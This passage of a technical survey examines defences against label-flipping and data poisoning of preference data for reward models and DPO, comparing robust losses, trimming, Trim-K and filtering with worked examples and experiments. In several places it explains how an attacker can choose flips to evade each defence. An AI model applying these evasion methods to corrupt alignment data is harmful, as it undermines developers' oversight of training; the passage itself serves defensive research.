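The cap used in the experiments does have an effect. One experiment comes close to an attack, because Bukharin and colleagues flipped the labels with the largest true reward gaps in each batch of simulated robot tasks. The table gives the trained policy's return as a share of what it would earn with the true reward, first for log-loss and then for R3M.

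| Task | 6.25% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of nine cases, but the gain was often smaller than the variation between runs. Both methods failed at 25%. These flips should also be easier for R3M to handle, because they contradict the model most strongly. An attacker who chose close pairs would trigger the cap less often.

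The language model experiments flipped labels at random. R3M combined with DPO beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarisation with up to 20% of labels flipped. It also won without any added flips. On dialogue, its win rate against the starting model was then 64.1%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary DPO. R3M gave a non-zero outlier term to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summarisation ones.

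### Predicting which labels flipped

A flip rate that varies with the comparison is more realistic than a constant one. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability e for each comparison from the length of the responses, how predictable their text is and the model's current reward gap. Their method, FA-DPO, then maximises the likelihood of the observed labels, each of which has probability

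(1 − e)σ(m) + e(1 − σ(m)).

Training alternates between the flip model and the language model. For a fixed e between 0 and 0.5, the loss is redescending. At e = 0.1, a label to which the model gives a 1% probability has a weight of 0.07 instead of 0.99. In the running example, a flipped label at the true gap still has a weight of 0.50, down from 0.73.

Xu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the flip model converges quickly if the preferences are correct. Neither result covers learning both the preferences and the flip probabilities from scratch. That is impossible in the running example because, after the 10% attack, the labels fit equally well with a gap of 0.54 and no flips, a gap of 0.68 and 10% random flips, or a gap of 1 and 21.6% random flips. Replacing the flip probability e with 1 − e and reversing the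 gap also leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the method can't distinguish honest labels from completely reversed ones in any group of comparisons that the flip model can single out.

The starting point therefore matters, and one of their experiments is consistent with this. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 77% to 85% when both models trained together from the start, and 97% to 99% when the flip model had a warm-up period first.

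With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO reached 70.8% accuracy on the UltraFeedback dataset with the small model Pythia-1B, while the next best method reached 54.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 78.9% and 66.6%. A randomly generated rule based on the same types of features chose which labels to flip, and FA-DPO's flip model used only the length features. The flips therefore depended on content, but they followed a pattern that the defender could learn. An attacker who flips labels on one topic while matching the lengths of the honest comparisons would leave no such pattern.

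### Training against the worst case

Distributionally robust methods minimise the loss under the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. Most of them are designed to handle future preferences that differ from the training data, rather than to defend against an attacker.

Dr. DPO is the best-known loss built for noisy labels. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) derive it as a worst-case method, but the formula uses the best case, the nearby distribution under which the labels are most likely. In effect, it multiplies each label's weight by σ(m)^(1/β′), so labels that are more likely under the current model count for more. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback* lists Dr. DPO among the losses that are not redescending, but this factor does go to zero for labels that are very unlikely under the model.

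Dr. DPO has no correction like Bianco and Yohai's. In the running example, β′ = 2 doubles the log-loss gap whatever the labels are, and at the default β′ = 1 the best-fitting gap is infinite for any majority. Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO with random flips on Anthropic's dialogue data. With no added flips, its accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 63.6% for ordinary DPO. With 40% added flips, the accuracies were 58.8% and 55.2%, so most of Dr. DPO's 3.6-point advantage was present before they flipped any labels.

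Other methods are truly pessimistic. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from an estimated preference probability q for each comparison and shifts it toward the response the model currently ranks lower, by at most an amount proportional to √(q(1 − q)). *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) lets a fraction r of each label's probability move to the opposite label, which adds a penalty of r·max(m, 0) to the log-loss, so fitted gaps shrink as r grows. It also allows for shifts in the prompts and in the mix of user groups. Its convergence theorem concerns the best fit to the observed distribution, which an attacker may already have changed.

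In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) make the reward estimates pessimistic by subtracting a margin from each one, with larger margins for responses that have fewer comparisons. If the labels are honest, the true reward is within this margin of the estimate with high probability. The method raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 in a simulated grid world, but accuracy on human dialogue preferences stayed at 58%. Like confidence intervals, the margins cover only sampling error. In the running example with 1,000 labels, the standard error of the gap is about 0.07, while flipping 10% of the labels moves the gap by 0.46.

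The next table shows the fitted gap in the running example under each type of loss.

| Loss | Honest labels | 10% random flips | 10% chosen flips | 25% chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| Bianco–Yohai | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| Correction for a 10% random rate | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.68 | −0.09 |
| Conservative DPO, ρ = 10% | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.43 | −0.06 |
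| R3M, λ = 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.21 | 0.88 | −0.15 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.07 | −0.15 |
| TPO's label penalty, r = 10% | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

The losses that give larger gaps after the attack also inflate the gap when there is no attack. TPO's penalty produces a tie at 25% of flips, but it already does so from 17.5%, when most labels still favour the better response.

### Convex losses and random flips

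With several kinds of comparison and a linear reward, even random flips can reverse a ranking. Long and Servedio (2021) restate their 2010 theorem in *The perils of being unhinged*. It covers log-loss and every other smooth, convex loss that never increases with m, has a negative slope at m = 0 and approaches zero as m grows. For any such loss and any random flip rate between 0 and one half, there is a dataset that a linear model can classify perfectly without flips, but minimising the loss with flips gives a linear model that is wrong half the time.

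*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) describes this type of dataset. A version with preferences has four equally common comparisons, with difference features (1, 0), (0.02, −0.02), (0.02, −0.02) and (0.02, 0.10), and honest annotators who always prefer the first response. Weights of (1, 0) rank every pair correctly. If 10% of the labels then flip at random, log-loss on each comparison is lowest when the first response's reward exceeds the second's by log 9, or 2.2. The fourth comparison can only approach that gap if the second weight is large. The fitted weights are about (2.5, 9.3), which rank half of the pairs in the wrong order because the gap on the two middle comparisons is −0.14.

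If honest preference labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, maximum likelihood, which minimizes log-loss, finds the true weights given enough data. The theorem does not contradict this. Random flips break the model because no linear reward matches all the altered probabilities, so different kinds of comparison favor different values of the shared weights.

The theorem doesn't apply to the known-rate correction because the correction's linear term makes the loss negative for large m. As the assumed rate approaches one half, this term dominates and the method approaches the "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, which gives every label the same weight. Random flips don't change the classifier that minimises the unhinged loss under a limit on the length of θ. But Long and Servedio show that this classifier can be wrong half the time even on clean, separable data.

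Mansour and colleagues trace the failure to the linear model. They extend the theorem to losses that treat the two labels differently, then show that richer models such as decision trees learn the best possible predictor on the same data despite the flips. A neural reward model that can fit each kind of comparison separately would avoid the problem too. Each kind would then behave like the running example, with its own reversal fraction, and evidence from one kind could not be used to correct another, whatever the loss.

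## What is gained by leaving comparisons out?

Statisticians use "trimming" for two ways of leaving comparisons out of the fit to limit the effect of false labels. One rule drops the comparisons whose labels are least likely under the current fit. With binary labels, this inflates reward gaps even when no label has been falsified. The other rule drops the comparisons where a flipped label could do the most damage, whatever their current labels are. This can undo an attack on the dropped comparisons, but an attacker who knows the rule can flip labels on others.

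### Dropping the least likely labels

The trimmed likelihood estimate fits the weights θ to the part of the data that agrees with them best. For a trimmed fraction ε, it minimises

Σ ℓ(mᵢ), summed over the comparisons i in S,

over both θ and S. Here S is any set of (1 − ε)n comparisons, mᵢ is the fitted gap in the direction of label i, and ℓ is the log-loss. There are far too many sets to try them all, so Awasthi and colleagues analyse an algorithm that alternates between choosing S and fitting θ:

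1. Discard the εn labels with the largest numerical values.
2. Start from θ = 0.
3. From the remaining labels, keep the (1 − 2ε)n that are most likely under the current θ.
4. Fit θ to the kept labels by maximum likelihood, with its length limited to R.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a round improves the average log-likelihood by no more than a small amount η.

The algorithm includes Step 1 because it also handles labels that are counts or real numbers, where a single false label can be very large. Preference labels are bounded, so the examples below skip Step 1 and drop a fraction ε of the comparisons in total.

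In the running example, 731 of 1,000 honest labels favour the better response. At θ = 0 every label has a probability of one half, so the first 100 labels to drop are an arbitrary choice. If the algorithm picks them at random, the first fit gives a gap of about 1. Labels for the worse response then have a probability of 26.9%, so the next round drops 100 of those. That leaves 731 labels against 169, and the gap rises to log(731/169) = 1.46. Another round would drop the same labels, so the algorithm stops.

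| Labels | Fitted gap, maximum likelihood | Fitted gap, 10% trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| 10% random flips | 0.78 | 1.16 |
| 10% flipped against the better response | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 10% flipped in its favour | 1.59 | 2.49 |

After the attack against the better response, the trimmed estimate of 0.85 is closer to the truth than the untrimmed 0.54. This is mostly luck, because trimming always raises the estimated gap and this attack happened to lower it. When the attack also raises the gap, the error is 1.49 with trimming and 0.59 without. Trimming also fails to find the false labels. Only about 27 of the 100 dropped labels are false in the first attack, and none are in the second.

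The sign of the gap still follows the majority, so the reversal fraction stays at 23.1%, but the alternating algorithm can get the sign wrong with fewer flipped labels. For example, if an attacker flips 20% of the labels and the defender trims 20%, then after the flips 531 labels favor the better response and 469 favor the worse. Dropping 200 labels that favor the worse response gives a gap of 0.68, and dropping 200 that favor the better one gives −0.35. Both solutions are stable, because the dropped labels are the least likely ones under each fit. The positive gap has the higher likelihood, but an algorithm that starts from a negative gap may never reach it. If the defender always trims as much as the attacker flips, this second solution appears once the attacker flips more than 15.4%.

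### The theorem and its proof

Awasthi and colleagues prove a bound for labels that count successes in m trials, such as the number of annotators out of m who preferred the first response. If an attacker corrupts a fraction ε of these counts, then with high probability the error is at most a constant times

ε · √( log(m/ε) · log(1/ε) / m ).

An ordinary preference label is a single trial, so m = 1. The bound is then ε log(1/ε), which is close to the unavoidable error of order ε.

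The theorem assumes that only labels are corrupted and that the difference features are sub-Gaussian. The features must also have mean zero, which randomly ordering the two responses ensures. The true weight vector must have norm at most R, and ε must be below a small, unspecified constant. The defender must know ε because the algorithm uses it to decide how much data to drop. The number of comparisons must be at least of order d/ε², where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features and ε = 5%, that is about 1.6 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

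The proof has two parts. The first shows that the algorithm stops at an approximate stationary point, meaning a θ̂ from which a small step towards the true weights θ* would barely improve the likelihood of the kept labels. More exactly, the average gradient of their log-likelihood, measured along the direction from θ̂ to θ*, is at most a small γ. Because the curvature of the loss is bounded, a step in that direction would otherwise improve the fit by more than η, and the algorithm would have continued. Setting η = ε² makes γ of order ε.

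The second part shows that every approximate stationary point lies near θ*. Let D be the distance between θ̂ and θ*. The remaining honest labels pull the estimate towards θ* with strength at least cD minus a term of order ε log(1/ε), for some constant c. This holds no matter which honest labels the algorithm dropped, because any subset containing nearly all of a well-behaved dataset has almost the same averages as the whole, a property called resilience.

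The remaining corrupted labels pull the other way. Taken together, they can't be less likely than the honest labels the algorithm dropped, because otherwise swapping the two groups would have improved the fit. This limits their residuals, the differences y − σ(θ̂·x), and so limits their pull to order ε log(1/ε). At a stationary point the two pulls nearly balance, so D is of that order too.

Trimming helps the proof only by limiting the residuals, and two-way labels don't need that help because their residuals never exceed 1. Using this fact throughout the proof improves the bound to ε√log(1/ε). Maximum likelihood reaches the same rate without trimming. For single preference labels with good coverage, the theorem therefore shows that trimming is fairly safe but gives no reason to prefer it.

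Maximum likelihood has better constants, at least in one case. In the earlier example with standard Gaussian features and true weights near zero, flipping 5% of the labels moves maximum likelihood by 0.43. If the defender also trims 5%, the same attack moves the estimate by 0.69. The attacker has already flipped the labels that contradicted the false direction most strongly, so trimming removes the honest labels that contradict it next most strongly. Trimming also does harm without an attacker. If annotators have no preferences and label at random, trimming 5% still produces a weight vector of length 0.27, in a direction set by sampling noise.

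### Why trimming exaggerates

Čížek (2006), in *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models*, traces the problem to a cancellation that trimming destroys. Consider comparisons with a true gap g and difference feature x, and set θ to the true weights. Labels for the first response occur with probability σ(g), and each contributes (1 − σ(g))x to the gradient of the log-likelihood. Labels for the second occur with probability 1 − σ(g), and each contributes −σ(g)x. On average the two contributions are

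σ(g)(1 − σ(g))x and −σ(g)(1 − σ(g))x,

which cancel. If the rule drops only the surprising label, the expected one has nothing to balance it and pushes the fitted gap up. Čížek concludes that the true weights do not satisfy the condition for an optimum at any trimming share between 0 and 1, so more honest data will not correct the error.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows an error that depends on ε and need not vanish as data accumulate. In the running example, trimming a small fraction ε of honest labels raises the gap by about 3.7ε. At 1%, the increase is 0.04, well within a bound of order ε log(1/ε). At 10%, it is 0.46, which is not negligible, but the theorem covers only small ε and leaves its constant unspecified.

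Exaggeration can also change rankings when there are several kinds of comparison. The reward in the earlier example has a weight of 1 on politeness and 1.5 on accuracy. If annotators judge 500 pairs of each kind honestly, about 91 labels favour the less accurate response and 134 favour the less polite one. The 91 are more surprising, so 10% trimming removes all of them and only nine of the 134. The remaining accuracy labels are unanimous, so only the limit R keeps the accuracy weight finite, while the politeness weight is about 1.07. A response that is one unit more accurate and five units less polite than another has a true reward 3.5 lower, but the model ranks it higher if R is large enough.

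Čížek uses the term "separation" for the case where some choice of weights puts every label left after trimming on the correct side. In the running example, separation occurs once the defender trims 26.9% of honest labels. If an attacker has already flipped 10% of the labels in favour of the better response, trimming 16.9% is enough.

### When each pair has many labels

The classical results on trimming are much more encouraging, but they concern other kinds of data. Vandev and Neykov's *About Regression Estimators with High Breakdown Point* studies estimators that keep the k best-fitting of n observations. In linear regression with p features, these estimators have a breakdown point of (n − k)/n, provided that k is between (n + p + 1)/2 and n − p − 1 and the features are in general position. With 1,000 observations and 10 features, keeping 506 observations gives a breakdown point of 49.4%.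 Many earlier robust methods for two-way data couldn't have a breakdown point above 1/(p + 1), which is 9.1% for 10 features.

The proof requires the loss to grow in every direction. A set of loss functions is d-full if, for any d of them, the values of θ at which all d losses stay below a given constant form a bounded set. Suppose an attacker replaces n − k observations. The other k are still honest, so the trimmed loss at the original estimate stays below some constant C. At any θ far enough away, at least one of any d honest losses exceeds C. The k best-fitting observations always include at least d honest ones, so a distant θ can't minimize the trimmed loss.

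This argument fails for a single preference label because the label's loss goes to zero as the fitted gap grows in its direction. Vandev and Neykov therefore require grouped data, in which annotators label each pair several times and each response wins at least once. Every group's loss then grows as the gap becomes extreme in either direction. They say ungrouped two-way data "cannot be considered here". If the estimator keeps k of m groups, its breakdown point is (m − k)/m. This fraction refers to corrupted groups, and it guarantees only that the estimate stays finite.

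Grouping also improves accuracy. In Awasthi and colleagues' bound, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is now the number of labels per pair. Maximum likelihood does not improve in this way, because an attacker who controls a group controls every label in it.

For example, suppose 1,000 pairs each have a true reward gap of 1 and a group of 100 labels. If an attacker makes every label on 100 of these pairs favour the worse response, maximum likelihood estimates a gap of 0.65. But an uncorrupted group typically has 73 labels for the better response, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a group with none is extremely unlikely. Trimming 10% of the groups therefore removes the corrupted ones and brings the estimate back to 1. A more careful attacker would have to keep each corrupted group close to 73, where it does little harm. Most preference datasets for language models have only one or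 a few labels per pair, so this defence is rarely available.

### Dropping comparisons whatever their labels

The cancellation still holds if the decision to drop a comparison does not depend on its label. Čížek's symmetrically trimmed estimator ranks comparisons by the probability of their less likely label, whether or not an annotator gave that label, and drops those with the lowest probability, which have the largest fitted gaps. The estimator converges to the true weights on honest data. In the running example, all fitted gaps are equal, so it drops comparisons without regard to which response their labels favour. This leaves the honest gap at 1 and the attacked gap at about 0.54.

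Čížek shows that keeping fewer comparisons doesn't always make this estimator more robust. If it keeps h of n comparisons, an attacker can force the estimate to zero by inserting about h/2 pairs of points with identical features and opposite labels. The breakdown point is therefore at most one third, and Čížek suggests keeping about three quarters of the data.

In simulations where the trimmed estimator kept 75 of 100 observations, its mean squared error on clean data was 1.01, compared with 0.26 for maximum likelihood. Čížek then moved 5% of the points and gave them wrong labels. When those points lay far from the rest, maximum likelihood's error rose to 2.04, while the trimmed estimator's rose only to 1.04. When they lay at a moderate distance, maximum likelihood still did better, at 0.69 against 1.00. Using the trimmed fit only to choose weights for a weighted maximum likelihood fit kept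 the error between 0.35 and 0.39 in all three cases. The symmetric estimator was weakest when the false labels were on points with ordinary features, which is what happens when an attacker can only flip labels.

Trim-K, which Yang and colleagues proposed for DPO in October 2026, ignores the labels too, and even the fit. A flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, so each comparison has an impact score that the defender can compute before training:

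sᵢ = β‖xᵢ‖,

where β is DPO's scale factor and xᵢ the difference feature. The score is the same whether or not an attacker has flipped the label. Given an upper bound K on the number of flips, Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the other N − K. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but multiplies the loss of the one ranked r, for r up to K, by exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). As τ approaches zero this becomes Trim-K, and for very large τ it becomes ordinary DPO.

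Yang and colleagues compare the gradient of the defended, attacked loss with that of ordinary DPO on the full honest dataset. The difference has two parts. The defence bias is the error that dropping comparisons would cause even if all labels were honest. The surviving attack bias comes from flips among the comparisons that remain. If s₍ⱼ₎ is the jth highest score, then

surviving attack bias ≤ K·s₍K+1₎/(N − K),

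defence bias ≤ (K·s₍K+1₎ + s₍1₎ + … + s₍K₎)/N.

The trained parameters can also move by at most the sum of the two biases divided by the curvature of the trimmed loss, however long training lasts, provided that training stays within a bounded region. Long difference features contribute the most curvature, so dropping them makes the divisor smaller.

Without any defence, K flips can shift the gradient by at most (s₍1₎ + … + s₍K₎)/N, and this sum also appears in the bound on the defence bias. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons have a score of 2, the rest have 0.5, and K = 1,000. Trim-K reduces the attacker's largest possible shift from 0.2 to 0.056, but the defence bias may be as large as 0.25. The guaranteed bound on the total is then 0.306, which is worse than the 0.2 without a defence. The actual defence bias can be much smaller if the remaining comparisons have nearly the same average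 gradient as the full set. Whether Trim-K helps depends on this actual bias, and Yang and colleagues say their theorem does not rank the methods.

An attacker who knows the rule can also work around it. In the running example all scores are equal, so Trim-K has to break ties. If it drops 100 comparisons and the attacker flips 100 of the other 900, the gap falls to 0.49, slightly below the 0.54 without a defence. The same happens in the earlier example with pairs one unit and five units apart. Without a defence, flipping 5% of all labels reduced the weight from 1 to 0.48. Trim-K would remove 5% of the comparisons, all from the five-unit pairs, but the attacker can flip labels on the remaining five-unit pairs and reduce the weight to 0.46. Trim-K works best when a few comparisons have much higher scores than the rest and K is large enough to cover them all.

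### Trim-K in experiments

The largest experiment used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, 384 fixed text features and a linear reward. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, or 48,000, and gave the defence the correct K. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy trained on honest labels and the one trained on flipped labels, over 100 candidate responses per prompt. A value of 0 means the policies are identical on those responses. Some versions also had a quadratic penalty that kept the parameters close to their starting point.

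| Flipped labels | DPO | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| Highest impact scores | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.080 |
| Targeted attack | 0.289 | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.130 | 0.118 |

Trim-K's best result follows from how Yang and colleagues built the attack. They flipped exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes, so all the remaining labels were honest. The 0.018 is pure defence bias, and training on honest data with the same K gives the same figure. (Soft-Trim-K's cost on honest data was 0.007.)

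The targeted attack, a harder test, used the greedy method described earlier to steer training in the opposite direction from the honest labels. Only 42% of the flipped comparisons were among the 48,000 with the highest scores. Trim-K therefore removed about 20,000 false labels and 28,000 honest ones, and false labels still made up a quarter of what remained. The resulting policy was further from the honest one than with no defence. The penalty reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered it only to 0.118. The scores helped a little, since removing the same number of comparisons at random gave a divergence 0.009 higher.

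Yang and colleagues also tested the correction for a known rate of random flips. Its divergence was the lowest of all methods when the flips were random, at 0.010, but reached 1.079 under the targeted attack, nearly four times that of undefended DPO.

The next table shows results from repeating the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 comparisons from three datasets. Its divergences cover only two responses per prompt, so they can't be compared with those above.

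| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
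| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

Without the penalty, Trim-K never clearly beat ordinary DPO. When the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, the penalty did more harm than the attack. The penalty helped on all three datasets only when the attacker flipped at least 20%, far more than most defenders would expect.

A defender must also choose K without knowing how many labels are false. With 20% of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues varied the assumed share of false labels from 0% to 32% and used held-out data to select the value that brought the policy closest to one trained on honest labels. For Trim-K, the selected value was 0% in eight of nine runs without the penalty and usually 32% with it. A real defender couldn't make this selection because they wouldn't have the honest policy for comparison.

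The scores are harder to use in a neural network, where the effect of a flip changes during training. In a small test with eight hidden units and 30% of labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO and 0.297 for Trim-K. The penalty reduced these to 0.141 and 0.115. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered Trim-K's divergence to 0.106 with the penalty, but only to 0.294 without it, which is still worse than no defence.

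## When do filtering and robust mean estimation help?

Filtering and robust mean estimation help against an attacker who writes or selects the responses, but do almost nothing against one who only flips labels. Malicious points have to push an average in the same direction to move it far. When the attacker writes or selects the responses, this usually spreads the data out in that direction, which a defender can detect. Flipping labels also moves the average, but it adds no spread for a defender to detect.

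### Estimating a mean in many dimensions

Suppose honest points follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with an unknown mean and variance 1 in every direction, and an attacker controls a fraction ε of the data. In one dimension, the median is a good estimate of the mean, because an attacker who adds 5% of the points can shift it by only 0.066.

Malicious points are harder to detect in high dimensions because honest points are also far from the mean. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical honest point is √4,096 = 64 away. If 5% of the points are malicious and all lie 64 away in the same direction, they shift the average by 3.2. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that discarding points at this distance would discard the honest ones too.

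Taking the median of each coordinate separately doesn't solve this. Suppose the malicious 5% exceed the true mean by 1 in every coordinate, which again puts them 64 away. Each coordinate's median then moves by 0.066, and the combined error is 0.066 × 64 = 4.2, which is worse than the plain average's 3.2. In general, both the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) can have errors of order ε√d.

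Tukey's median avoids the factor √d by using every direction, not just the d coordinate axes. If the sample is large, the true mean's component along every direction is within 0.066 of the data's median in that direction. Any other vector that meets this condition is within 0.066 of the same median along the line joining it to the true mean, so the two are at most about 0.13 apart, whatever d is. However, computing Tukey's median is NP-hard in general, and Diakonikolas and Kane's version of the search for such a vector takes time exponential in d.

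### How a filter works

Until 2016, no known efficient method had an error independent of the dimension d. The methods found that year use the fact that outliers that shift the average also increase the variance. If a fraction ε of the points shifts the average by δ in some direction, those points must lie about δ/ε away in that direction on average, so they add at least about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there.

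For example, let 5% of the points scatter around a spot 10 away from the true mean, with the same spread as the honest points. They shift the average by 0.5. Along the line towards them, the variance rises from 1 to

1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75,

while in all perpendicular directions it stays at 1. The direction of greatest variance thus points at the attack, and standard linear algebra finds it quickly, as the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. A filter repeats four steps:

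1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction of greatest variance.
3. If that variance is close to what honest data would produce, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, remove points at random with probability proportional to their scores, and return to step 1.

In the example, the malicious points score 9.5² + 1 = 91.25 on average and the honest ones 0.5² + 1 = 1.25. The malicious 5% account for 79% of the total score, so about four of every five removed points are malicious. *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (Prasad, Balakrishnan and Ravikumar, 2019) removes one point per round. Other versions remove every point above a random threshold, or lower the points' weights instead of deleting them.

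The filter deletes some honest points. Diakonikolas and Kane total the scores of only the εn highest-scoring points, and show that malicious points account for at least half of this total while the variance is well above its honest level. Each round therefore removes, on average, at least as many malicious points as honest ones. Since there are at most εn malicious points, the filter removes at most a small multiple of εn honest points, with probability at least 2/3.

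Some malicious points may survive the filter, but they can't move the mean far. If the filter stops once the variance is at most 1 + λ, a surviving fraction ε can shift the mean by only about √(ελ). With ε = 5% and λ = 0.15, the shift is at most about 0.087.

An attacker may also be able to delete honest points. Deleting the 5% furthest out on one side moves the mean by 0.11 and lowers the variance to 0.81, so a filter based on variance does not detect the attack.

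### Rates, limits and computing time

The achievable error depends on the tails of the honest data. If they are no heavier than a Gaussian's and the covariance is known, filtering achieves an error of order ε√log(1/ε) with about d/ε² points. If the defender knows only that the variance is bounded, the error is of order √ε, with about d/ε points. At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, these errors are about 0.021 and 0.1. For d = 4,096, the sample sizes are about 41 million and 410,000.

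No method can guarantee an error of smaller order than √ε in the second case. An honest distribution might have 1% of its points 10 away in one direction, which moves its mean by 0.1 and raises its variance by only 1. An attacker who corrupts 1% of the data could produce the same dataset.

These theorems don't establish a useful breakdown point. Diakonikolas and Kane's result on randomised filters requires the honest data to keep roughly the same mean and variance after losing any 6ε of the points. They define this property only for losses below one half, so the result can't cover an ε of 1/12 (8.3%) or more, and other, unspecified constants lower the limit further. The filter itself may tolerate more corruption. In the example, malicious points would still account for 76% of the total score if they made up 20% of the data.

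For Gaussian data, the best possible error is of order ε, and filtering's error is larger by a factor of √log(1/ε), which is 1.7 at ε = 5%. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) close this gap under mixture contamination in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*. Their algorithm runs in almost linear time. It filters along several perpendicular directions at once, then searches exhaustively in the few that remain suspicious. They also achieve the optimal rate for linear regression with Gaussian features.

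Under replacement contamination, probably no efficient algorithm can close the gap. The evidence is for statistical query algorithms, which use data only through estimated averages. Any such algorithm needs more than polynomial time to estimate a Gaussian mean with error of smaller order than ε√log(1/ε).

The gap between the optimal error and what efficient algorithms can achieve may be larger for data with heavier tails. If the fourth moments are bounded, the optimal error is of order ε^(3/4), or about 0.03 at ε = 1%. But there is evidence that, without further assumptions, efficient algorithms can't improve on order √ε, which is 0.1 at the same ε.

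### When most of the data is malicious

If honest points are a minority, no method can return one reliable estimate. An attacker who controls 80% of the data can build four clusters that look just like the honest one except for their means. List-decodable learning relaxes the goal to a short list of estimates, at least one of which must be close to the truth.

If a fraction α of the points is honest, about 1/α candidates suffice. A direction of large variance no longer shows which points are bad, so the filter instead splits the data into overlapping subsets, at least one of which keeps nearly all the honest points, and then filters each subset again. The best possible error is of order √log(1/α) for Gaussian data and 1/√α for data with bounded variance. At α = 20%, these expressions are about 1.3 and 2.2.

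A developer given five candidate rewards would need some trusted comparisons to choose between them. Even then, a list can't make up for uninformative labels. In the running example, suppose only 20% of the labels are honest and the whole dataset splits evenly between the two responses. A reward gap of any size in either direction fits these data, so no short list is guaranteed to contain one near the truth.

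### From means to rewards

The gradient of the log-loss is also a mean, the average of (σ(θ·x) − y)x over all comparisons. In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) therefore run gradient descent with a robust estimate of this average at every step. Each step shrinks the distance to the true weights by a constant factor and adds an error proportional to the error in the gradient, so the final estimate is close to the true weights if the gradient errors are small.

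For logistic regression with p features and unlimited data, they prove an error of order √(ε log p) under mixture contamination, provided ε is below an unspecified constant. The log p comes from the mean estimator they use, and using a filter instead would remove it. In linear regression, the permitted ε also shrinks when the features vary much more in some directions than in others. Logistic regression avoids this because σ(θ·x) − y never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the gradients don't grow without limit as θ moves away from its true value.

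In one simulation, the attacker flipped the labels of one class and multiplied those points' features by p². Maximum likelihood then mispredicted almost every clean test label, while the robust method's error grew only in proportion to ε. Because the attack changed both features and labels, it doesn't show how the method performs against label flips alone.

Estimating a robust gradient at every step is slow, so *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) trains the model to completion first. It then computes each data point's gradient at the fitted weights, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, removes the points whose gradients lie farthest from the mean in that direction, and retrains. If the gradients of the uncorrupted points have bounded variance, the final weights satisfy the first-order condition for a minimum of the true loss to within order √ε. If the loss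 also has enough curvature, the error in the weights is of order √ε.

Without guaranteed curvature, the result for logistic regression bounds only the excess loss, at about ε^(1/4). At ε = 1%, that is 0.32 before constants and logarithms. This guarantee is weak, because a model that gives every label a probability of one half has a total loss of only 0.69.

The experiments were more encouraging. On a spam dataset with 5,116 features, Sever's error rose from 3% to at most 7.3% when planted emails made up 1% of the data. The other defences, which included dropping the points with the highest loss, had worst-case errors between 13.4% and 20.5%. When planted emails made up 3% of the data, Sever's error sometimes reached 13.5%, because the model classified some of them correctly until others had been removed. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4%.

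Later work is faster but has not made the guarantee for logistic regression much stronger. *Robust Regression Revisited* (Jambulapati, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for replacement contamination that runs in time nearly proportional to the size of the dataset. The algorithm adds a penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss and estimates the penalised weights with an error of order √(Lε)/μ, where L bounds the features' variance in every direction and is at least μ. With L = 1, μ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, the error is 1 before constants. At this μ, the penalty also shrinks small weights to about 71% of their true values, even if all the data are honest.

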